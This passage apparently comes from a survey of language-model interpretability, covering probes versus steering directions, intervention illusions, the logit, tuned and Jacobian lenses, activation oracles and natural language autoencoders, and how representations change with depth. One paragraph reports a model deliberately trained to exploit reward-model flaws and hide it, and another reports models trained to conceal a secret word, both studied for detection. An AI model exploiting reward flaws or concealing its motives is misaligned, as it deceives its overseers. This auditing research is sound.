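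They ran the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, at a layer about 44% of the way through each model. The properties were truthfulness, with data from questions that invite common misconceptions, and sentiment, with data from Yelp reviews. For steering, they measured how much the log-likelihood of the true answer rose relative to the best false answer, or that of positive words relative to negative ones. Because stronger steering has larger effects overall, they compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same amount.

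In all six combinations of model and property, the best direction for detection differed from the best one for steering. Detection was best at λ between τ and 3τ, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference, the AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering was strongest at λ between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ moved the answers 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best ones for detection in 59 of 60 cases, and in 55 of those the best ranges for the two uses didn't overlap.

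The exact best direction for steering was much less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 27% to 56%, but when the probe and the steering used the same texts, this advantage vanished in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The study shows that a good detector may steer poorly, so one has to test the two uses separately, but it doesn't show that one should always steer with the mean difference. If steering along a probe's direction fails, that is also only weak evidence that the model ignores the property. In the example with noise, later layers could depend entirely on the first number and still respond weakly to steering along (1, −1).

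Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another using linear maps they had fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC. The mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by the thresholds fixed in advance, and the maps themselves may account for part of the loss.

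A last experiment steered the models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. The models abstained 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where they had given varying wrong answers, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they had kept repeating the same wrong answer. This kind of steering therefore helps least with confident errors, the errors readers are most likely to believe.

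Successful steering doesn't show where a property is located, either. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes using probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, an older open model, as the likely location of truthfulness. Steering with the mean difference worked much better at these heads than at random ones, which looked like strong evidence that the location was right. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the change for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well. They then tested 24 heads individually. For five of these, changing that head alone made the model about as truthful as broader fine-tuning did, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

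### How interventions mislead

An intervention can produce an activation that no real text would produce. The later layers were not trained on such activations, so a change in the output may reflect general damage. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), interventions on early layers reduced the AUROC to chance whichever kind of probe had supplied the direction, probably for this reason. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared methods by how completely they changed the target property and how little they changed anything else. No method was reliable at every layer, and methods that removed a property were far less reliable than those that switched it to another value. This is a reason to replace "spider" with "ant" rather than delete "spider".

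Later layers can also compensate for an ablated component. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and others, who found that components normally idle on a task can become active when an earlier component is ablated. The output then hardly changes, so the ablated component looks unimportant even though the model normally relies on it.

Patching along a direction can also mislead in the opposite way, by making an unused direction look important. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that turns an input x into three numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is always 0, so only h₃ carries the signal. Suppose we patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve h₃. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5, as it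 would if we had patched h₃ itself. This happens because the runs differ in h₁, and the patch moves part of that difference into h₂, which affects the output when it isn't 0.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, on sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and end with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary". They looked for a direction that encodes which name comes first, and measured how much patching it reduced the lead of the correct name over the wrong one.

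| What they patched | Reduction of the lead | After removing the part the next matrix ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in an MLP layer | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP activation didn't reduce the lead at all, so the large effect of a single direction within it was suspicious. The direction in the residual stream, by contrast, kept most of its effect, and other tests confirmed that the model used it. Makelov and colleagues also argue that editing weights can activate an idle pathway in the same way, which would explain how Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

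Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the removal test to h₃, the genuine signal in the tiny network, and get an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would also reject the genuine signal. Their result depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction shorter than length 1. At full length, the output is 5 for both h₃ and the misleading direction, so the test can't distinguish them in a network this small. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this example, because rotating the three numbers would make the misleading direction the genuine one. They argue that no rotation this simple would work in a real transformer, where it would have to mix different components.

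The objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. The patch in the MLP reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7% but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a signal, so one that accounts for half the lead matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

The two groups' measurements agree closely. Wu and colleagues' own direction in the MLP changed about 4% of answers. Their direction in the residual stream changed about 70%, close to the 74.8% that Makelov and colleagues report. The groups disagree about whether a pathway that only an intervention activates counts as a discovery about the model. Such a pathway may show what the model could do, but it doesn't explain an answer that the model gave while the pathway was inactive.

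## Turning internal states into words

A linear probe tests for one property, which somebody has to choose in advance. Researchers would train a spider probe for the prompt about web-spinning animals only if they already suspected that the model represents "spider" before it answers "8". Other methods turn an activation directly into words, so people can find things they weren't looking for. The methods that need the least compute, called lenses, multiply the activation by one or two matrices and return a ranked list of tokens. Those that need the most give the activation to a second language model, which writes a description.

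### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens applies a language model's last step, the unembedding, to an earlier layer. For the activation hₗ after layer ℓ, it gives

softmax(U norm(hₗ)),

where U is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is a rescaling that the model always performs just before it. The result is what the model would predict if all later layers added nothing.

This assumes that the middle layers store information in the same directions that the unembedding matrix reads, which is only partly true because later layers convert information from one form to another. An early activation may hold "spider" along a direction that the unembedding matrix turns into nonsense. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows this in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. For the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the lower layers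 gave tokens such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

The tuned lens adds a translation step. For each layer, researchers fit a matrix and a list of offsets that bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. This works, but it favours the final answer over the intermediate steps that researchers want to see. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, whose *Global Workspace* study supplied the spider prompt, compared the lenses on a question that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers with "red" by way of "Mars". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% depth onwards and ranked "Mars" lower. It had learned which answer tends to follow from such an activation, so it skipped the intermediate step. In the first third of the model, its matrix left the activation almost unchanged, and its advantage over the logit lens came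 from the offsets, which are the same for every text.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues replaced the fitting with a measurement of cause and effect. If one changes an activation very slightly, the final residual stream changes too, at the same token and at later ones. A Jacobian is the matrix that records these changes: the entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final stream per unit of change in the j-th number of the activation. They computed it for 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each and averaged over the texts, over the positions t where the change starts and over the positions t′ where it arrives:

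Jₗ = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t)], with t′ ≥ t.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses this average as a shortcut through all the remaining layers:

softmax(U norm(Jₗ hₗ)).

If Jₗ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

Averaging matters because the Jacobian from a single text reflects both what a direction stands for and how the model uses it in that text. Suppose a direction stands for France, and a small push along it raises the score of "France" by 1 in every text. In one text out of ten, which asks for a capital, the same push also raises the score of "Paris" by 3. The Jacobian from that text alone would label the direction "Paris". Averaging over all ten texts reduces the effect on "Paris" to 0.3 and leaves the effect on "France" at 1, so the direction is correctly labeled "France".

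Counting the effects on later tokens also helps. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection by Dehaene, Naccache, Nanda and others that Anthropic commissioned. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", but "basketball" is a very unlikely next word, so a lens that considers only the next word is unlikely to show it. Nanda also explains why the J-lens doesn't skip ahead as the tuned lens does. A tiny change to the activation doesn't set off the further computations that would normally follow from the concept, so the Jacobian mostly captures what the activation already holds.

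Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these concepts best on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions. On those questions, however, ablating its direction for the hidden concept disturbed the output about twice as much as ablating the logit lens's or the tuned lens's direction. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, as expected of a method not built for prediction. It needed only ten texts to outperform the other two. *J-Space* reports that in the small Gemma model, "spiders" topped the J-lens list at layers 22 to 24, before the logit lens showed anything useful.

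Each row of the matrix UJₗ, called a J-lens vector, is a direction that corresponds to a token. There are more of these vectors than dimensions, so one could write any activation as a combination of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only combinations of a few vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights, and call the set of activations these can produce the J-space. In the layers they measured, the J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. In roughly the first third of the model, the J-lens produced mostly noise.

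### Swapping one word for another

To test whether the model uses a word on the J-lens list, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged two J-lens vectors inside an activation. If V is the matrix whose two columns are the vectors for "spider" and "ant", the exchange is

c = V⁺h, h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c).

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amount of each vector in the activation, and σ swaps the two amounts. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" ends up with 0.5 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and the rest of the activation stays the same.

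Swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector changed the answer about the web-spinning animal from "8" to "6". Across 50 two-step questions, swaps of this kind produced the answer that fitted the new intermediate concept in 70% of cases in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer directly, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the "ant" vector does not work simply by containing a little of "6", because both swaps should then work at the same depth.

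They also built vectors for the intermediate concepts from average activations, without using the J-lens, and split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they fixed the J-space amounts for the concept at their original values, so that later layers couldn't restore the concept there, swapping the remainder changed the answer in 6% of questions.

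The report test uses the same split. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was high on the J-lens list. Swapping it for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". They repeated this over 14 categories, using replacements from outside the model's ten most likely answers. They then counted how often the replacement reached the top five.

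| What they swapped | Replacement in the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of a concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

For the last two rows, Gurnee and colleagues computed each concept vector by taking the activation just before the model answers a request such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part made up only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. Because the J-lens is built from effects on output words, some link between it and what a model reports is guaranteed. The gap between 59% and 5% is more informative, but it comes from changes scaled to equal size. In the original concept vector, the J-space part is only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The test therefore shows that the J-space part has much more influence per unit of length, but doesn't measure how much each part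 contributes at its natural size. The remainder's 5% fell to zero when they held the J-space amounts fixed, which is better evidence that reports depend on the J-space.

The language test separates information that a lens can read from information that affects the answer. The model saw a passage whose language was obvious but never named, and performed one of four tasks. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-lens vectors for the passage's language and another language across the tokens of the question. For a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were:

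| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway (it does) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the language's name appeared on the J-lens list about equally often in all four tasks. The swap changed nearly every answer in the first two tasks and hardly any in the last two. So although "Spanish" was on the list while the model was continuing the passage, this was not what kept the model writing in Spanish. The model could still use the Spanish words in the passage and everything in its activations outside the two swapped directions. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space serves reporting and flexible reasoning, while routine tasks bypass it. They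 compare it to a global workspace, which in neuroscience is a store that makes information available to many brain processes at once.

A concept in such a store should be usable for many purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way changed the model's answers to questions about the capital, the language and the continent. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the fitting answer only 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was weak on the J-lens before the swap, especially with numbers. The J-lens may have the wrong direction for these concepts, or the model may handle them outside the J-space.

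### Concepts longer than a token

The J-lens has directions only for the individual tokens in the vocabulary. "Blackmail" takes more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so it shows up as "black", and a person has to guess the rest. The lens's output is also a list without grammar, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear on it without any sign of how they are related.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to fill the first gap with a template lens. They had Claude write passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 words and stop just before the word would appear. The direction for a word is then

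(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_word − μ),

where μ_word is the average activation at the end of that word's passages, μ is the overall average and Σ describes how activations vary. This is the same family of directions that Sadeghi and Becker compared for probes and steering. On two-step questions, the J-lens found fewer and fewer of the hidden concepts as they grew from one token to four, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. The price is a return of the tuned lens's fault: the template lens sometimes shows the final answer too early, probably because it too depends on correlation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) derives a direction for each candidate phrase from the phrase alone and then ranks the candidates against the activation. Both methods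 need a list of candidates, so they give up some of the freedom to find the unexpected.

Which phrases count as single tokens also depends on the model. Nanda and two junior researchers built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model whose vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. On lines that could be either prose or verse, the list showed phrases meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence", followed by "song" or "poem". A model with an English vocabulary might do the same thing but have no single token that would reveal it.

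### Does the J-lens work on other models?

The J-space is unlikely to be a product of training Claude to act as an assistant, because Gurnee and colleagues found it already functioning in a version of the model that had only learned to predict text. Looking for it in another company's model is a stronger test of whether it is an artefact of how Anthropic trains Claude, and the results of that test are mixed.

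Nanda's group used only 25 texts for the Qwen lens. They confirmed that English words appear as intermediate steps in tasks in other languages, and that swapping these words changes the answer. They also reproduced a test with misspelt words. Swaps in the report test had a weak effect in the expected direction. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda attributes to a possible mistake by the group or to Qwen being the weaker model.

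On two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. If the vectors for "France" and "Paris" share a large component, a model can get from champagne to Paris without first identifying France, and swapping "France" is just a weak way of swapping "Paris". The difference in depth is evidence against this explanation in Claude, but Nanda's group had no such evidence for Qwen. So far, most of the evidence that the J-lens finds real steps in two-step recall comes from Anthropic's own models.

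Nanda nevertheless finds the main claims convincing and expects the J-lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them. This seems right, because the lens sometimes misses concepts and sometimes shows words that don't affect the answer.

### Letting a language model read the activation

Expressing an idea like "the user seems to be a nurse who is worried about a patient" takes a reader that writes sentences, because a ranked list of tokens can't convey it. The obvious candidate is the model itself. Patchscopes, a method by Ghandeharioun and others, copies an activation into an unrelated prompt, for example in place of a word that the prompt asks the model to explain, and lets the model continue. The method requires no training, but it assumes that the model can interpret the activation in its new place. This assumption can fail. *Natural Language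 Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that an untrained copy of a model wrote nonsense when given a mid-layer activation in place of a token's embedding.

An activation oracle is a copy of the model, lightly retrained to take an activation and a question, such as "Is the model aware that this is a test?", and write an answer. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the training questions have known answers: what a hidden instruction said, whether a text belongs to some category, or which tokens came just before or after the activation. Nobody has verified answers about what a model represents but doesn't express, so researchers have to assume that skill at the training questions carries over to questions about those representations.

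Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rewording a question changed scores by up to 10% in either direction. The oracles also confidently made things up. When asked about an answer on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a story about users choosing a memorable brand name. Part of the problem is that a language model can write a plausible answer from the question alone. The researchers deliberately kept the training simple, using a single narrow set of questions, so better oracles may make things up less often.

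### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being given a question, so it can't guess its answer from one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic, and independently Slava Chalnev, had the idea of testing the description by trying to rebuild the activation from it.

1. Choose one layer of the target model, run the model on a large collection of texts, and save activations from that layer, each rescaled to length 1.
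2. Make two copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the chosen one, reads the explanation and outputs a guess at the activation.
3. Give both copies a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 writes short analyses of texts that break off at random points. The verbaliser learns to produce the analysis from the activation at the break, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the analysis.
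4. Train the two together without the analyses. The verbaliser writes explanations z for an activation h, and the reconstructor turns each into a guess ĥ(z). The error is the squared distance ‖h − ĥ(z)‖². The reconstructor learns to reduce it directly, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for a smaller error.
5. During this stage, penalise the verbaliser for drifting away from the way it wrote after the warm start. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes, this discourages descriptions that the reconstructor can use but a person can't understand.

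Inspecting an activation afterwards requires only the verbaliser, which reads just the layer chosen in step 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose a layer two-thirds of the way through each of the three Claude models in their main evaluation (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6).

The method takes a lot of compute. On Gemma 3 27B, the joint training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so reading every position becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A J-lens readout takes one matrix multiplication per layer, plus the unembedding.

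### What the reconstruction score guarantees

The standard score for an NLA is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄, and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The warm start alone reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

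A high score means that the explanations carry a lot of information about the particular activation, but a person may not be able to find it. In early runs without the warm start, some explanations became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the finished NLAs for a private code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

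A high FVE also does not guarantee that an explanation includes the important parts of an activation. The FVE weighs each part by its variance, and the J-space part, on which the model's reports depend, accounts for at most a tenth of the total variance. An NLA with an FVE of 0.8 could in principle omit the J-space part entirely. There is no evidence that this happens, but it would not be detectable from the FVE alone.

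Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also tested the explanations on five tasks with known answers, such as recovering a user's occupation from hints in the text. Performance rose with training in all three models, though some gains were small. On a classification task, for example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% after the warm start to 86%.

The researchers also used the reconstructor for steering. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it" and which the model normally rhymed with "rabbit". At the line break, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then rebuilt an activation from the original explanation and another from the edited one, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the added difference was scaled up enough,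 "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", but the steering succeeded only about half the time and some lines were garbled.

### Fluent but invented explanations

NLA explanations contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. Such errors tend to fit the subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were more often true than those about names or quotations, and that statements recurring at several neighbouring tokens were more often true than isolated ones. They advise reading the explanations for themes and repeated statements.

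The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat throughout training, even though a false statement might be expected to make the activation harder to rebuild. On average, deleting a true statement did hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false statement that fitted the subject also hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. Naming the wrong chronicle from the right dynasty, for example, probably still helps the reconstructor identify the subject as Korean history, so training does little to remove the error.

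All these checks compare an explanation with the text given to the model. But people most want to verify statements about the model itself, such as that it suspects a test, and no text can settle those. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call even a wildly implausible explanation false. If an NLA describes a baking recipe as a text about dogs, dogs probably play no part in the model's computation, but nobody can rule that out. More can be done about plain factual errors. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a new training method for a similar kind of reader produced false patient names in clinical summaries far less often than training on questions and answers did.

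A deeper objection is that the explanations may be an artefact of the verbaliser's training. For the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each text. A verbaliser trained this way will write about a model's thoughts whether or not the activation contains any. The verbaliser is also a copy of the model under study, so it might draw on its own knowledge instead of the activation.

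In one test, researchers deliberately made a version of Haiku 3.5 misaligned by training it to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. An automated auditor with an NLA could identify this motive without seeing the training data. The NLA's own training texts had not mentioned the flaws, but its starting weights came from the misaligned model and already contained information about them. However, the result depended on the layer. Explanations from an NLA for a layer just before the midpoint mentioned reward models, whereas those from NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through did not, although they often named individual biases. If the verbaliser had only been repeating information from its starting weights, the choice of layer should have made little difference.

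Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) give a clearer answer in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They studied models that had learned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of each concealing model and gave the difference to an NLA made for the original model, which had never learned the secret. The NLA still produced the right word for most of the concealing models, so the word must have come from the activations. This supports trusting an NLA when it names a concept that its own weights are unlikely to have supplied, though it isn't evidence that the surrounding sentences are accurate.

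## What changes from early to late layers

Testing whether deeper layers are more abstract requires a measurable definition of "abstract". Under one useful definition, a representation is abstract if it stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning or the rule does not. The last layer can't meet this definition because it is tied to the next token, so the open question is about the layers before it. Researchers have reached different answers partly because they have also used other definitions, such as how much context a property depends on or how useful an activation is for sorting texts.

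### Grammar before meaning

The best-known evidence for the claim comes from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They trained probes on a 24-layer version of BERT for eight labelling tasks from linguistics, from parts of speech to coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). BERT uses the words on both sides of each position, unlike models that generate text from left to right.

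For each task they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If Δₗ is the improvement in score from adding layer ℓ, the expected layer for the task is

Σ ℓΔₗ / Σ Δₗ.

Suppose a score rises from 70 to 80 with layer 1, to 85 with layer 2 and to 90 with layer 3. The expected layer is then (1·10 + 2·5 + 3·5)/20 = 1.75. A second measure is the average layer under the weights that a single probe learned when reading a weighted mix of all layers.

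By both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. This order is only a tendency. Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, but information about meaning was spread over nearly all of them. The two measures also differed on which layers matter. For many tasks, the largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suspect that shallow shortcuts solve the easy examples early.

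The order can also differ in individual sentences. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. They changed the label to an organisation, the sports team, after identifying "toronto" as the thing being "smoked", which is a matter of meaning.

### Stages in models that write text

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of older open models. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy, except when the first layer was deleted or swapped, which ruined the predictions. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. These results are hard to reconcile with a strict sequence in which each layer needs the finished work of the layer below.

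They propose four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens; changes to the first layer are catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | Build up properties of the text | Probes improve, but the logit lens gets little closer to the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn these properties into candidate next tokens | From about halfway, the logit lens approaches the final prediction |
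| Residual sharpening | Remove what would blur the prediction | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Only the first two stages resemble increasing abstraction, and the last two lead back to tokens. Lad and colleagues warn that the stages overlap and that they describe averages over many kinds of token.

Later work has located the first stage more precisely. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used patching to study how Llama2-7B assembles English words from several tokens. They traced the process to layer 1, where attention brings in a signal from the word's earlier tokens and the MLP combines it with the embedding of the last token. A probe on early activations distinguished successful from failed assembly with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.97.

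### CKA and intrinsic dimension

Probe accuracy by layer follows only one chosen property through the model, so researchers also use measures that need no labels.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two layers treat the same texts as similar. For each layer, one subtracts the average activation and fills a matrix with the dot products between every pair of texts. If the matrices for two layers are K and L, then

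CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over all pairs of texts. Suppose activations are single numbers, and one layer gives 1 for a text about spiders, 1 for a text about ants and −2 for a text about bread. A layer that gives −3, −3 and 6 has a CKA of 1 with the first, because it groups the texts in the same way. A layer that gives 1, −2 and 1 puts spiders with bread, and its CKA with the first is 9/36, or 0.25. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, the score runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation and overall scaling. This makes it suitable for comparing layers that store the same information along different directions. It doesn't reveal what the grouped texts have in common.

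Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which activations vary locally. Points along a curved thread have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though each needs three coordinates. A common estimate uses the distance rⱼ from an activation to its j-th nearest neighbour:

d = 1 / average of log(rₖ/rⱼ),

taken over all activations and all j below some fixed k. The idea is that the number of neighbours within a given distance grows faster in more dimensions. If doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours, d is about 1, and if it quadruples the number, d is about 2.

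### Middle layers are often the most useful

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, used each layer's activations as summaries of texts in 32 tasks that involved classifying, grouping or ranking them. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by between 2% and 16%. The best layer was often near the middle. The best of many layers will sometimes beat a single fixed layer by chance, but chance wouldn't repeatedly put the best layer near the middle in several kinds of model.

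They also found that the middle layers of some models compress a text. To measure this, they took the activations of all tokens in a text and calculated

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the activations' total squared length that falls along the i-th principal direction. The number eˢ is roughly how many directions the text occupies. Four equal shares give 4, while one share of 97% and three of 1% give about 1.2. In Pythia, S fell sharply in the middle layers. The fall deepened during training and was larger in larger models, though the largest of these had only a billion parameters.

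The curve depended on the kind of model. S stayed high throughout BERT, and Mamba, which processes text with a running memory instead of attention, compressed it less than Pythia did. In four image models, the layers became steadily more useful up to the last one, while a fifth, the only one that predicts an image piece by piece, had its best layers in the middle. Skean and colleagues conclude that predicting the next piece causes the compression. This explanation fits the image models well, but compression can't be the whole reason middle layers are useful, because BERT's intermediate layers also beat its last.

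A layer's usefulness for a task is only indirect evidence that it represents the input abstractly. A layer can be good for sorting reviews by topic because it represents the topic abstractly, or because it still clearly represents the words typical of each topic.

### The same rule in different words

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, tested independence from wording more directly. They wrote word sequences that follow patterns such as ABBA, using two vocabularies with no words in common. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" follow the same rule. Each prompt contained two complete examples of one of six rules and the first three words of a third. They trained a linear probe to identify the rule using one vocabulary and tested it on the other. As a control for word identity, they trained a second probe to identify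 the last word in the prompt.

In Qwen3-8B, the main model studied, the rule probe did best in the middle layers, where the word probe did worse. The rule probe can't have succeeded by recognising words, because the two vocabularies don't overlap. In the same layers, CKA between the representations of the two vocabularies rose and intrinsic dimension fell.

Some details of the design limit the conclusion. The probes read only what a layer adds to the residual stream, hₗ − hₗ₋₁, so the middle layers seem to add less information about the word itself, but the word may still be in the stream from earlier layers. The three visible words narrow the six rules to two, so a probe that recognises only the repetitions among those words would be right half the time. Accuracy therefore has to exceed 50%, not just the one in six of random guessing, to show that the model has carried over the rule from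 the examples. For CKA, the rules were three or four words long, so some of the alignment may reflect length.

Intrinsic dimension is the least convincing part of the evidence. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five models and linked the first full abstraction of the input to a phase of high intrinsic dimension. Zhang and colleagues measured activations while a model wrote answers to maths problems, whereas Cheng and colleagues used three collections of input texts, which may explain why their results differ. Whatever the reason, a high or low dimension alone is not a sign of abstraction.

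Interventions gave stronger evidence. Skipping middle layers disturbed later layers most. Zhang and colleagues also ranked attention heads by how much they seemed to combine information from several sources rather than preserve it. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy on maths problems fell faster when they removed the combining heads first than when they removed heads at random, and it fell least when they removed the preserving heads first.

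The curves varied between models. The region with the most combining heads came earlier in Qwen3-4B and was broader in Qwen3-14B. In Llama 3.1 8B the two kinds of head alternated across the intermediate layers, and Gemma's profile was noisy. Zhang and colleagues count all of these as the same pattern, but they require only that the strongest region lie away from the outermost layers, a criterion many different curves would meet.

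### Letters in late layers

If representations became more abstract with depth, information about spelling should appear in early layers. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues tested this in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), using 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained probes to identify features such as a word's last letter, and tested them on words not seen in training. They read the activations at the word in a plain statement (“The word "cat" appears in this sentence”) and at the end of an unfinished sentence that calls for the answer (“The last letter of the word "cat" is”). They subtracted the accuracy of the best simple predictor, which used facts such as the word's length, from each probe accuracy.

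As the simple picture predicts, about 70% of the signal at the word itself was already in the embedding, before any layer had run. The share was 73% for the last letter and 82% for the most frequent letter, but a little over half for the first letter.

The question added a second signal at the end of the prompt. It had an early part, at about 10% depth, that was similar in models of every size, and a part beyond half depth that grew with model size. For the last letter, accuracy above the simple predictor was as follows:

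| Model | At the word, no question | At the end of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.7 points | 25.7 points |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 34.4 points | 43.4 points |

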